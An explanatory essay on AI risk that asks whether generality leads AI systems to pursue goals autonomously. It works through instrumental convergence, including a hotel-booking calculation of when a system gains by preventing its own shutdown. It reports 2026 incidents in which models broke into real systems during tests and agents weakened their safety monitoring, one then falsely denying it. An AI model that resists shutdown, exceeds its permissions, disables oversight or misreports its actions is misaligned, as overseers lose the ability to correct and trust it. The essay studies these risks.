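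Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI as a goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning AI that can learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. The researchers would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills, because a list of everything worth testing would be endless.

The theorem is a weak argument against general-purpose models because it averages over all possible problems, including meaningless ones, whereas real tasks often have a lot in common. Learning to program, for instance, may help a model reason about biology. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on related tasks can help, and that a broad system could match a specialist by developing specialised parts internally. Its users would see one model that does many things well.

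General-purpose models have also begun to take on work once left to specialised systems, such as robotics. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives results from an early version of a robotics test of how well language models understand physical surroundings and plan and carry out actions in them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75, GPT-6.2 Sol 78 and GPT-6.2 Astra 79, and Artificial Analysis is already adding harder tasks. The results cover only language models, so a purpose-built controller might still do much better.

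Specialists may also have less of a price advantage than Tomašev and colleagues expected. Sol almost matched Astra on the robotics test but costs a quarter as much per word, so a business may be able to use a cheap general-purpose model instead of a specialist.

General-purpose models also do well on ARC-AGI-3, whose unfamiliar games are close to the kind of test Goldfeder and colleagues wanted. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Astra did this by working out each game's rules and writing them down in its own shorthand. Goldfeder and colleagues considered such internal models of the world important for fast learning, but doubted that predicting one word at a time was the best way to get them.

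A model that learns a small game quickly may still be unable to learn a job. Astra's score depended heavily on whether the software preserved its reasoning, and Epoch AI found little sign that models learned from experience when they played a complex board game repeatedly. AlphaFold and other design tools remain important in biology, where language models often use them rather than replace them. For now, the evidence favours broad models that can call on specialist tools.

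Speed of learning would still be worth measuring, because a list of a system's current skills may understate what it could do after a little more training, as it would have for the virus-design models. Forecasters therefore need to know how much time, data and money it would take to add a dangerous skill to a model that lacks it.

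## Whether generality leads to autonomous pursuit of goals

A broad system is still a tool if people direct it at every step. Much of the interest in generality comes from the idea that a broad enough system would instead start to pursue goals with little direction. If that is right, breadth could be a warning sign of a loss of control even when a system has no single alarming skill.

In this debate, a system pursues a goal if it chooses actions for the outcomes they will produce and adjusts them when circumstances change. It doesn't need consciousness or feelings to do this, and the goal may come from whoever gave it the task rather than from the system itself.

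### Four claims about breadth and goals

People who connect generality with goals can mean quite different things:

- Generality brings goal pursuit with it. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, comes closest to this view. He argues that almost all sufficiently powerful systems will protect their goals, defend themselves and acquire resources. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, from the companion website to a book on AI risk, makes a similar claim about skill: as developers train AIs to be more effective, the AIs tend to become more driven.
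- Generality makes goal pursuit possible, but something else has to produce it. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argues in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) that agency is a set of abilities that won't arise unless training selects for them.
- Generality makes goal pursuit profitable. The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems which act for themselves will outcompete those that only advise.
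- Generality makes goal pursuit dangerous where it exists. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, sees the greatest risk in systems that are also autonomous and highly intelligent.

Someone can expect companies to build general systems that pursue goals without believing that generality itself produces those goals. But unless generality does produce goals, a forecaster can't infer from a system's generality score that it will pursue them.

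Omohundro's definition of an intelligent system weakens his support for that claim. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), which is based on the paper, he defines it as a system that tries to accomplish a goal by acting in the world. He therefore starts with a system that already has a goal and asks what else it will do, so his argument can't show that a broad system without a goal would acquire one.

### The argument in steps

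Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed Omohundro's idea, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* made it widely known. Together with Ngo's account of agency, it gives an argument with four steps:

1. An open-ended task leads to situations that nobody foresaw, so a system that does the task well has to plan in unfamiliar settings.
2. To plan, the system must predict the results of its actions. It needs a model of the world that includes the people around it and the system itself.
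3. A system that uses this model to compare many plans can find that a few intermediate aims, or sub-goals, help with almost any goal.
4. If the system chooses plans only by their results, it will pursue those sub-goals even when people object.

Bostrom lists five such sub-goals. An agent can keep working on its goal only if it continues to exist and still has that goal. It can also do more if it becomes more intelligent, develops better technology or acquires more resources. Bostrom calls this pattern "instrumental convergence". He combines it with the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. If so, nobody can rely on a very intelligent system to have humane goals.

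### One task followed through the steps

Suppose a hotel company gives a system a budget and access to its software, and asks it to increase bookings over the next year. No list of instructions could cover every storm, festival and price cut by a rival, so the system has to think of possible responses and predict how each would affect bookings.

Those predictions involve people, since guests react to prices and managers can reject a campaign. They also involve the system itself, because a plan that requires 10,000 personal replies works only if the system can send them. Once the system can model both the managers and itself, it can also model the managers switching it off in March.

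A larger budget, more data about customers and still being in operation in December would all help, whether the plan was to cut prices, redesign the website or attract conferences.

A rough calculation shows how shutdown enters the plan. Suppose the system brings in 100 extra bookings a month, and there is a 25% chance that the managers will switch it off after three months. The expected total is 0.75 × 1,200 + 0.25 × 300 = 975 bookings. If preventing a shutdown would cost 50 bookings, the expected total would rise to 1,150. In general, a system that counts only results gains from preventing a shutdown when

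chance of shutdown × results lost > cost of preventing it

Here the left side is 225 bookings and the right side is 50, and the calculation doesn't depend on fear or a desire for power.

This result holds only if the system counts nothing except bookings. If it also treated overriding its managers as equivalent to losing 200 bookings, it would accept the shutdown, because preventing it would gain only 175 bookings. The argument therefore applies to planners with incomplete goals, and how often training produces such planners is an open question.

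### Why a chess program does not resist shutdown

A strong chess program pursues a goal, examining millions of possible continuations and revising its plan after every reply. But its model of the world contains only the board, the pieces and the rules. It cannot represent someone switching off the computer, so however well it plays, it can neither predict that event nor choose a move to prevent it.

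Omohundro's best-known example, confusingly, is a chess robot that does resist being turned off. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) argues that a robot whose goal is to play good chess should avoid being turned off, because it would play no chess if it were off. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that the robot would want more computing power, and money for chess books and tutors.

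The robot and the chess program have the same goal, but the robot also knows about switches, money and tutors. Generality matters because it widens a system's model of the world, even if its purpose stays narrow. Giving a broad model one small job therefore doesn't necessarily make it as harmless as a chess program.

### Breadth and autonomy come apart

Autonomy does not always rise with generality. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profiles, the driverless car is more autonomous than the chatbot, although the chatbot is more general. "Engineering the future", a chapter of Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, gives a simpler example of autonomy without generality, a bot that bids in auctions.

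Question-answering models have broad capabilities but little autonomy. One may answer questions about medicine, law and engineering well, yet it does nothing until asked and stops once it has answered. Ngo can imagine such models improving until they answer questions that no human can, without becoming goal-directed. He compares them to the human visual system, which does very useful processing but has no goals of its own.

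Even Aguirre, who worries about AI that combines breadth with agency, did not expect breadth alone to produce agency. In a table based mainly on models from mid-2024, he estimated a 5% chance that scaling up existing methods would produce human-level agency, and a 90% chance that combining them with other known techniques would. He gave scaling a 70% chance of producing a human-level ability to reason about itself within its surroundings. On these estimates, a broader model would probably learn that it could be switched off, but developers would have to add other techniques to make it act on plans.

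### What goal-directed behaviour requires

Ngo breaks goal-directedness into six traits. Each is a matter of degree, and a system can have a lot of one and very little of another.

| Trait | What the system does | How a system could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understands that it is part of the world and affects it | Its model of the world leaves out itself and its outputs |
| Planning | Considers many sequences of actions, including long ones | It considers only how to divide a question into parts |
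| Consequentialism | Chooses plans by the value of their outcomes | It follows certain rules whatever the outcome |
| Scale | Takes account of distant and long-term effects | It is concerned only with small, local events |
| Coherence | Works as a whole towards one plan | Its parts compete with each other |
| Flexibility | Changes plans as circumstances change | It can carry out a plan but not rethink it |

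A calculator probably has none of these traits. A satellite navigation program is slightly consequentialist, because it sends drivers around congestion. The hotel system in the example needs a good deal of all six to resist a shutdown, so weakening any one of them could keep it from resisting.

Very large effects don't require all six. Ngo points out that humans came to dominate the planet without anyone planning centuries ahead. Many people each made a slightly better tool or explored a little further. Insects maintain complex societies by instinct, without understanding what their behaviour achieves. These examples weaken the inference that open-ended results require open-ended planning, but they give little reason to worry less about the results.

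Ngo also sees reasons why training could produce goal-directedness. In a complex simulated world, agents that think further ahead usually do better, so training would favour them. Competition with other agents would add to this pressure. Goals learned on small tasks might then extend to larger ones, much as some people now try to influence the next thousand years although evolution never selected their ancestors for doing so. Two equally general systems could therefore differ greatly in how goal-directed they are, which is a reason to look at how developers trained them.

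Omohundro describes another way systems could become goal-directed, by making their own preferences consistent. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It could keep paying to move to a city it prefers and end up back where it started, with less money. He argues that self-improving systems would remove such weaknesses and come to behave like perfectly rational agents maximising a single measure of value.

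This argument doesn't show that an agent will become fully consistent, or that a consistent agent will seek power. Bostrom notes that an agent which doesn't expect anyone to exploit its inconsistencies has little reason to spend effort on removing them all. Ngo adds that almost any behaviour maximises some measure of value. A system that always answers questions honestly and then stops could be perfectly consistent without seeking power.

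### When the sub-goals are not worth pursuing

Bostrom qualifies instrumental convergence in several ways. A program that can make exact copies of itself has less reason to protect any one copy. An agent with reliable expert advisers may gain little from becoming more intelligent, and one that faces equally powerful competitors may find that expansion takes more resources than it is worth. Most importantly, the argument applies only to agents whose final goals concern the future.

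In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) bases an objection on this last condition. If any level of intelligence can serve any goal, it can serve goals that are soon completed. A translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given. Acquiring resources would waste time, and a developer who rewarded both speed and quality would train such behaviour out.

The hotel example shows how much a time limit matters. If the system's task were only to set tomorrow's prices, about three extra bookings would be at stake, so giving up 50 bookings to prevent a shutdown would make no sense, however intelligent the system was.

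But a limit on quantity alone is not enough. Bostrom imagines an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep acquiring resources to recount them, since each recount would make it slightly more certain that there were 32. It would do so only if recounting didn't sacrifice anything else it cared about. A safely limited task therefore needs limits on time and resources as well as quantity.

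### Drexler's AI services

Drexler argues that a system able to do every task need not be a single agent. In his model of "comprehensive AI services", general ability belongs to a collection of systems as a whole, including some that develop new services.

For example, a company that needed to translate Basque contracts would ask a development service for a translator, test it and start using it. The translator would not redesign itself, and the development service would not go on to run the company. The translator might use extensive knowledge of law, history and psychology, but that knowledge would not give it aims beyond translating the contracts.

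Dividing the work also gives people more ways to control it. They can test each part, limit the information it receives and ask rival systems to criticise its answers. Drexler thinks agents that direct and modify themselves would add little value, because customers want the services rather than the agent. He expects people to hand over quick tactical decisions in markets and on battlefields, but to keep strategic decisions, where speed matters less.

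Drexler acknowledges that the services in this world could help people build dangerous agents, and that interactions among those services might produce agent-like behaviour that nobody designed. He also thinks people will probably build AGI agents unless someone actively prevents it, because so many want to.

Drexler's argument shows that general ability does not logically require a unified agent. It has been less accurate as a forecast of what companies would sell, since their main products are general-purpose models that can translate, write software and operate other programs in one session. But customers still mostly give these models tasks with a definite end, such as fixing a fault or writing a report, which is close to what he expected.

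### Why companies build agents

Branwen published the case for agents before Drexler's report, in response to Karnofsky's earlier suggestion of a safe "tool AI". Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which calculates the best route and displays it. An agent would calculate the best action in the same way and then carry it out. Karnofsky argued that if programmers can separate the two steps, they can have the software do the calculation and leave the action to people.

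Branwen objects on economic grounds that people are slow and make mistakes. By Amdahl's law, the time needed for human approval limits how much better software can speed up financial trading. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, the human partner was once an advantage, but by around 2007 teams were increasingly losing because of human errors, such as clicking on the wrong square. A company that keeps a person in the process for safety may therefore lose to one that doesn't.

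Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to study, how long to think and what experiment to try next. An agent could always act like a tool by only answering questions, so with enough experience to learn when action helps, it should do at least as well.

In this second argument, Branwen uses "action" very broadly. His examples include a neural network choosing which part of an image to examine, and that kind of choice gives a system no reason to pursue long-term goals or avoid being shut down. Choosing laboratory experiments is closer to the autonomy that worries people. The argument shows that some agency improves performance, but not that the best system would need every trait on Ngo's list.

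A tool could also lead people to use it as an agent. *Tools want to become agents* gives the example of asking a planning tool for the best way to achieve something with the resources available. The tool is one of those resources, and perhaps the most capable, so the best plan may be to let it carry out the work.

The economic argument has held up well. AI companies now compete to sell agents, and *If Anyone Builds It* attributes this to customer demand. Broader tasks strengthen that demand because, as Ngo notes, they make it more useful for a system to find methods that nobody specifically taught it.

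But customers want initiative within limits. The hotel company would pay for a system that filled its rooms, but not for one that resisted shutdown. Competition should therefore discourage disobedience that customers notice, but it would do much less to discourage a system from quietly exceeding its permissions if it delivered good results.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report, proposes building broadly capable AI without agency. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his co-authors describe a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One would generate theories to explain observations, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, with probabilities that reflect its uncertainty. Developers would train it to understand the world rather than to please people or bring about particular outcomes.

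If asked about the hotels, it might estimate a 70% chance that a price cut would raise bookings. Its model of the world might also include the managers' plan to switch it off, but it would have no preference about this because it would not choose its answers based on their effects. In terms of the four steps, it would have the model of the world but not the planner that uses the model to act.

Branwen's economic objection applies here too, since a company might still make more money from an agent. Bengio and his co-authors partly avoid the objection by giving Scientist AI a second use, as a guardrail for agents. Scientist AI would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and other software would block the action if the estimate was too high.

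A guardrail that blocks actions above a set probability of harm would need a very low limit for an agent that takes many actions. If the limit were one in 10,000, an agent that took a million actions just under it could be expected to cause about 100 harmful outcomes. The guardrail's estimates of harm would also need to be accurate in unfamiliar situations, where there is little evidence to learn from.

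Much would depend on how people used Scientist AI's answers. If a manager kept asking it what to do next and always followed its advice, the two together would behave much like an agent. The manager could still refuse, which is an important safeguard, but it would weaken if managers rarely refused or had much to lose by refusing.

### Where autonomy, generality and intelligence meet

Aguirre suggests reading AGI as "autonomous general intelligence", with intelligence meaning competence at mental tasks. He argues that only people currently combine autonomy, generality and intelligence at a high level, so a system that did so could replace them altogether. He also proposes tiers of regulation based on these properties.

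He thinks systems with only one of the properties are the easiest to manage. His examples are the bidding bot for autonomy, a small language model for generality and AlphaGo for intelligence. Systems that combine two are more useful but riskier. He would allow many of them as "Tool AI", as long as people made the key decisions or had strong guarantees about what the system could do.

The combination of intelligence, generality and autonomy matters because each makes it harder for people to keep control in a different way. Intelligence helps a system find plans that work, generality lets it do every step without human help, and autonomy gives people fewer chances to intervene. If a system lacks any one of these, people still have some way to stop it.

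This reasoning is much stronger for loss of control than for harm in general. The selling program in the flash crash was autonomous but neither general nor intelligent, and a tool for designing pathogens could be dangerous with very little autonomy. Aguirre accepts that tools could help people make weapons, spread disinformation or eliminate jobs, but he regards these as risks that societies can govern, unlike the risks from a system that people no longer control.

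His three properties also leave out what a system can affect, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel include as efficacy. They score it as follows, where "mediated" means the system can affect the outside world only through people.

| Power within the surroundings | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

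The same model can therefore score 1 in a simulation and 3 when it controls a machine. The scheme has no obvious place for an agent that acts directly on real computer systems, where there may be no person in between and no physical object to move. This gap is significant because AI agents do much of their work on such systems.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's remaining dimension, goal complexity, is the most relevant to whether a system has its own goals. Only at level 5 can an agent generate its own goals without any fixed limit, and they gave none of their four systems a 5.

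### How long models can work on a task

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest estimating goal complexity from how long a person would need to do the tasks a system can complete. METR's time horizons measure almost exactly this, and they rose from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about twelve for Opus 4.6.

These results show that models can pursue an assigned goal through many steps. That makes the first half of the four-step argument more plausible, because the models have to plan, notice mistakes and try something else. But METR chooses the tasks and decides what counts as success, so the results don't show what a model would do without an assignment.

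A model with a longer time horizon is not necessarily more committed to its goal. Small gains in reliability at each step can greatly increase the length of tasks a model can finish, as they may have done with exploits, without changing its goal.

Time horizons also overstate how long people can safely leave a model alone, because they measure the length of tasks that the model completes only half the time. Someone who needed it to succeed nearly every time would have to give it much shorter tasks.

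### Models that entered real systems

In 2026, several models went further in pursuing their tasks than their developers intended. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

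In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned. The models came across evidence that their surroundings were real but discounted it and carried on recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, so the problem was not unique to one company's training.

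People were responsible for much of this. They assigned the models to attack computers, told them that nothing was real, and made the connection by mistake. The misconfiguration increased what the models could affect without changing their skill, breadth or goals, so any assessment of an agent should include its efficacy.

### Goals of their own or too much persistence

There are two main ways to interpret the incidents. The models may have had goals of their own, such as gaining access to more computers, and used the tests as an opportunity. Or they may have pursued the assigned task too persistently and given too little weight to everything else. The two explanations lead to different predictions:

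| Question | Goals of its own | Excessive persistence |
|---|---|---|
| What does the unauthorised action help with? | Often something other than the assigned task | The assigned task |
| Does the model hide what it did? | Probably, if people would object | It has less reason to |
| What happens when the task ends? | It tries to keep what it gained | It stops |

Anthropic's findings fit excessive persistence better. The models did what testers had asked, but in the wrong place, and did not try to hide it. This is weaker evidence than usual, because a model that believed it was in a simulation might see nothing to hide. But that belief would also make the behaviour less sinister.

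Two cases at OpenAI are harder to interpret. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) reports that agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said that this could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. Weakening oversight could help with many different goals, and a system with something to hide would be expected to deny what it had done. The false denial could also be an ordinary error, since models often describe their own actions inaccurately.

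Excessive persistence can be a concern even if a system has no secret ambition. Omohundro's chess robot has only the goal its designers gave it, and the trouble comes from the unapproved things it does to achieve that goal. The 2026 incidents resemble the start of his argument, in which a system pursues an assigned task past the limits people meant to set. Anthropic's findings show no sign of the later part, in which the system protects itself or gathers resources for use beyond the task.

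It is also unclear how much generality contributed. Much simpler software can spread further than its author intended, as a self-copying program by the student Robert Morris did across the early internet in 1988. That program could not tell a test from the real world, so it could not stop on that basis. The Claude models could consider evidence about where they were, and better judgement would have led them to stop. A system with broad understanding can recognise a mistake as well as foresee a shutdown, and training affects which of these it acts on.

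Researchers could better separate the two explanations by giving one model many unrelated tasks in a sealed environment, with chances to gain access that would not help with some of them. If the model took access even when the access would not help with its assigned task, persistence in that task could not explain why.

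## How each view orders near-term and long-term risks

Forecasters would draw different priorities from the incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems. Someone who tracks single dangerous skills would want better tests of hacking ability. Someone who fears the combination of breadth and autonomy would ask why the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Someone who thinks adoption matters most would see the misconfiguration that connected the models to the internet as the urgent problem.

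### Four sets of priorities

Few people have written down a full programme for any of the four positions, so the table gives what each one implies.

| What predicts impact | Harms to prevent first | What to monitor | Research to fund | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill in one dangerous domain | Engineered pathogens and attacks on essential services | The hardest biology and hacking tasks any system can do, including specialised tools | Laboratory trials with novices, screening of DNA orders, removal of dangerous material from training | A disaster caused by a system that had passed every test of a single skill |
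| Breadth | Mass unemployment, and people losing influence as AI replaces them | The share of work that only people can do | Measures of breadth, and ways to share income and power if few people have paid work | AI that can do nearly every job but remains a tool for years |
| Breadth with autonomy | Loss of control | Unauthorised actions and attempts to avoid oversight | Supervision of agents, reliable shutdown, and broad systems without goals, such as Scientist AI | Broad agents that work for years with wide permissions and always accept correction |
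| Adoption by society | Harms from systems already in wide use, such as accidents, unfair decisions and overreliance | Use, permissions and reports of incidents | Field studies, investigation of incidents, and ways to make institutions more resilient | A new system that transforms many industries within months of its release |

Some of these positions are much easier to test than others. If a new system transformed many industries in a few months, that would be strong evidence against the adoption view, and no one would have to be harmed to get it. But it might take a disaster to show that the skill view is wrong. Years of good behaviour by autonomous agents would be reassuring but not conclusive, because a capable system might cooperate only until it had a chance to do otherwise.

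The automation of AI research may provide an earlier test. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the forecasters behind *AI 2027* expect progress to accelerate rapidly around the time AI automates AI research, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual change.

### Narrow and near-term, general and long-term

People often treat narrow AI as a near-term problem and general AI as a long-term one. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, examined how researchers used the labels "near-term" and "long-term". The usual near-term examples, such as biased algorithms and self-driving car accidents, came from narrow systems, while the usual long-term examples involved AGI or superintelligence.

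Prunkl and Whittlestone argue that the labels combine four separate choices about what to study:

- Capabilities: current systems, or much more advanced ones.
- Impacts: immediate effects, or effects much further in the future.
- Certainty: well-understood problems, or more speculative ones.
- Extremity: effects of any size, or mainly very large ones.

Each of these is a matter of degree, and a person's position on one does not determine their position on the others. For example, research on how today's biased algorithms might entrench inequality for generations would concern current capabilities but distant impacts. Prunkl and Whittlestone think researchers have neglected questions like this partly because they fit neither the near-term nor the long-term label.

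Mixing up the dimensions also leads people to argue past each other. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni argued that superhuman AI was not a threat, citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument for the threat did not assume superhuman AI was close.

However, Prunkl and Whittlestone do not separate skill from breadth. Their capabilities dimension runs from current to "much more advanced" systems, and a system could become more advanced in either way. Treating breadth as a separate dimension makes it possible to test the usual pairing directly:

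| | Harm that has already occurred or may have | Possible future harm |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow system | The 2010 flash crash | A pandemic caused by a virus that someone made with a biological design tool |
| General-purpose model | Lost work for translators, and flattery that may have contributed to suicides | Loss of control of autonomous agents |

The pairing would predict only the top-left and bottom-right cells, but the other two are also plausible. The evidence for those two is uneven, since it is hard to show how many job losses or suicides AI has caused, and nobody is known to have made a working human pathogen from an AI design. Even so, a system's breadth is a poor predictor of how soon it will cause harm.

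The pairing was more accurate when Prunkl and Whittlestone wrote their paper, because most AI products in use then were narrow. Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, general-purpose models have become one of the main sources of near-term problems.

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) defends the related idea that failures of narrow systems are confined to particular domains and therefore limited in scope, even when the consequences are dire. But a harm within one domain can affect the whole world, as a pandemic would. The article's examples of narrow systems include GPT-4 and two Claude models, so "narrow" here seems to mean anything short of AGI.

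### Why the two camps disagree

Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, calls the two camps "presentists" and "futurists". Presentists usually prefer to work on systems they can examine. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Some futurists want to build a machine as intelligent as a person. Others believe future lives matter as much as present ones, and turn to AI because they think it could affect a great many of those lives.

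Counting future lives can change priorities even if everyone agrees about the probabilities. Suppose a project would reduce the chance of human extinction by one in a million. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, it would save 8,000 lives on average. If extinction would also prevent a trillion future lives, the figure rises to about a million. Someone who counts those future lives might fund this project ahead of one that would certainly save 100,000 people, while someone who does not would choose the second. This disagreement does not depend on whether general intelligence or narrow capability better predicts AI's impact.

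Baum points out that presentists and futurists can both appeal to equality. Presentists oppose racial bias in sentencing because everyone's life matters equally, and some futurists give the same reason for focusing on the much larger number of people not yet born.

Baum thinks the more important division is between people who develop AI for its own sake and people who want it to benefit society. He proposes three activities that presentists and futurists could both support:

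- encouraging AI researchers to take responsibility for the social effects of their work
- research on avoiding unintended harm that would apply to AI at any level of ability
- policies that bring technical experts into government and create lasting institutions

He suggests emphasising near-term issues in practice, because researchers and politicians already care about them. Habits and institutions built for today's systems might then still exist when more advanced systems arrive.

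*Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019) also argues that each camp needs the other. Futurists have reason to care about the policies and collaborations people develop now, because these could affect long-term outcomes. Presentists could use the futurists' work on forecasting and contingency planning.

An article from the Future of Life Institute (2018) goes further and finds little competition between the camps for money or talent. People who care most about social justice will tend to work on biased algorithms, and those who care most about the distant future will tend to work on superintelligence. If either group stopped, its members would not necessarily join the other. This is plausible for individual researchers, but less so for a government institute with a fixed budget and a week to test a new model. If its staff spend that week testing the model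 on biology, they cannot also test whether it resists oversight.

### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

Present harms may contribute to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential to thrive. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause such an outcome. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, such as a superintelligent system taking control. In an accumulative one, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

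To illustrate the second kind, suppose a society can recover from any shock smaller than 10. Five AI-related problems each lower that limit by 1, so the society can recover only from shocks smaller than 5. A shock of 6 then destroys it, although neither the shock nor any of the five problems would have done so alone. In reality, the problems might also make each other worse, which would lower the limit further.

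Kasirzadeh imagines a 2040 in which fabricated content has made rational public debate almost impossible, insecure household devices have given criminals new ways to attack, and mass surveillance has eroded trust. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments that no longer trust each other fail to cooperate, until regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

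None of the systems in this scenario has to be an AGI. If Kasirzadeh is right, how society adopts AI could affect the worst outcomes as well as the average ones. A decisive catastrophe may not require broad capability either, because Kasirzadeh's account of it also includes narrow systems with extreme, uncontrollable abilities in one domain.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey, one respondent blamed catastrophic risk on "slow structural harms to society that accumulate" rather than on rogue AI. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) proposes that existing AI could make other existential risks worse even if it never caused a catastrophe directly.

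One objection is that past civilisations have collapsed without human extinction. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, citing COVID-19, which quickly disrupted economies everywhere. But societies recovered from COVID-19, and their connections helped them share research and vaccines. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, cite an analysis in which an irrecoverable collapse is possible but extremely unlikely. The case for a gradual catastrophe is therefore stronger than the case for a gradual existential catastrophe.

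Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting problems. Kasirzadeh replies that real societies are complex, so a realistic account of risk has to be complex too, and that better monitoring could provide early warnings. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because until researchers can measure how close a society is to its limit, almost any bad news could seem to confirm the theory. Kasirzadeh recommends simulations as a next step.

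Kasirzadeh proposes different monitoring for the two kinds of catastrophe. An international body would watch the development of the most advanced systems to prevent a decisive catastrophe. To prevent an accumulative one, separate bodies would watch particular sectors and share their findings, much as financial regulators look for problems that could spread from one bank to another.

### What 272 experts put first

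For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

For each risk in their area of expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide. The experts did this twice, once assuming that governments and companies would take no new measures against AI risks and once assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective ones.

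These five risks had the highest average severity without new measures:

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | Chance of catastrophe, practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
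| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

No single position explains this list. Weapons and cyberattacks fit the skill view, while competition and concentration of power depend more on institutions. The category of dangerous capabilities includes weapons development, deception and a system's ability to copy itself, so an expert could rate it highly because of one skill or because of what several could do together. Saeri and colleagues did not ask whether the harm would come from narrow or general systems.

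The results are another reason to doubt the usual assumption that extreme risks are long-term. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 without new measures. Even with practical measures, they gave inequality and unemployment an 11% chance, compared with 9% for misaligned AI (systems whose goals conflict with people's).

A loss of $100 billion, only about 0.1% of the world's annual output, counts as a "catastrophe", so a 21% chance of catastrophe does not mean a 21% chance of a million deaths. The experts were not trained forecasters, and people who specialise in a risk may overestimate it. The order of the top five also means little, because their average severities differ by only 0.05. The experts answered before Claude Mythos Preview and the break-ins of 2026, which might have changed their ratings.

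When Saeri and colleagues asked everyone to choose three top concerns from the full list, weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8% chose them. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use, the category closest to the mental health harms of chatbots, ranked eighth as a concern but twentieth for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest the experts may have worried about things the severity scale did not fully capture.

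### Whether fear of catastrophe crowds out present harms

If people can worry about only so much, talk of extinction might make them care less about biased algorithms or lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024. All three took place in the United States, and the second also took place in the United Kingdom.

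Three groups of participants each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential risks from AI, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated various outcomes, for example by how likely AI was to cause them or how serious they would be.

Reading about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the 0.12 increase was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests.

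In the second experiment, there was some evidence that reading about existential risk may distract people from immediate harms. Those who had read about it rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after the correction. There was no such drop in the third experiment, which had more participants. In all groups, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

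This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make the public indifferent to present harms, but much weaker evidence about governments and funders. Participants can give every risk a high rating, but an official who spends a million dollars on one problem cannot spend it on another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the experiments leave open how talk of existential risk affects funding, political agendas and regulators' attention. A more direct test would have officials divide a fixed budget after reading different briefings.

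### Dangers that attention to AGI may hide

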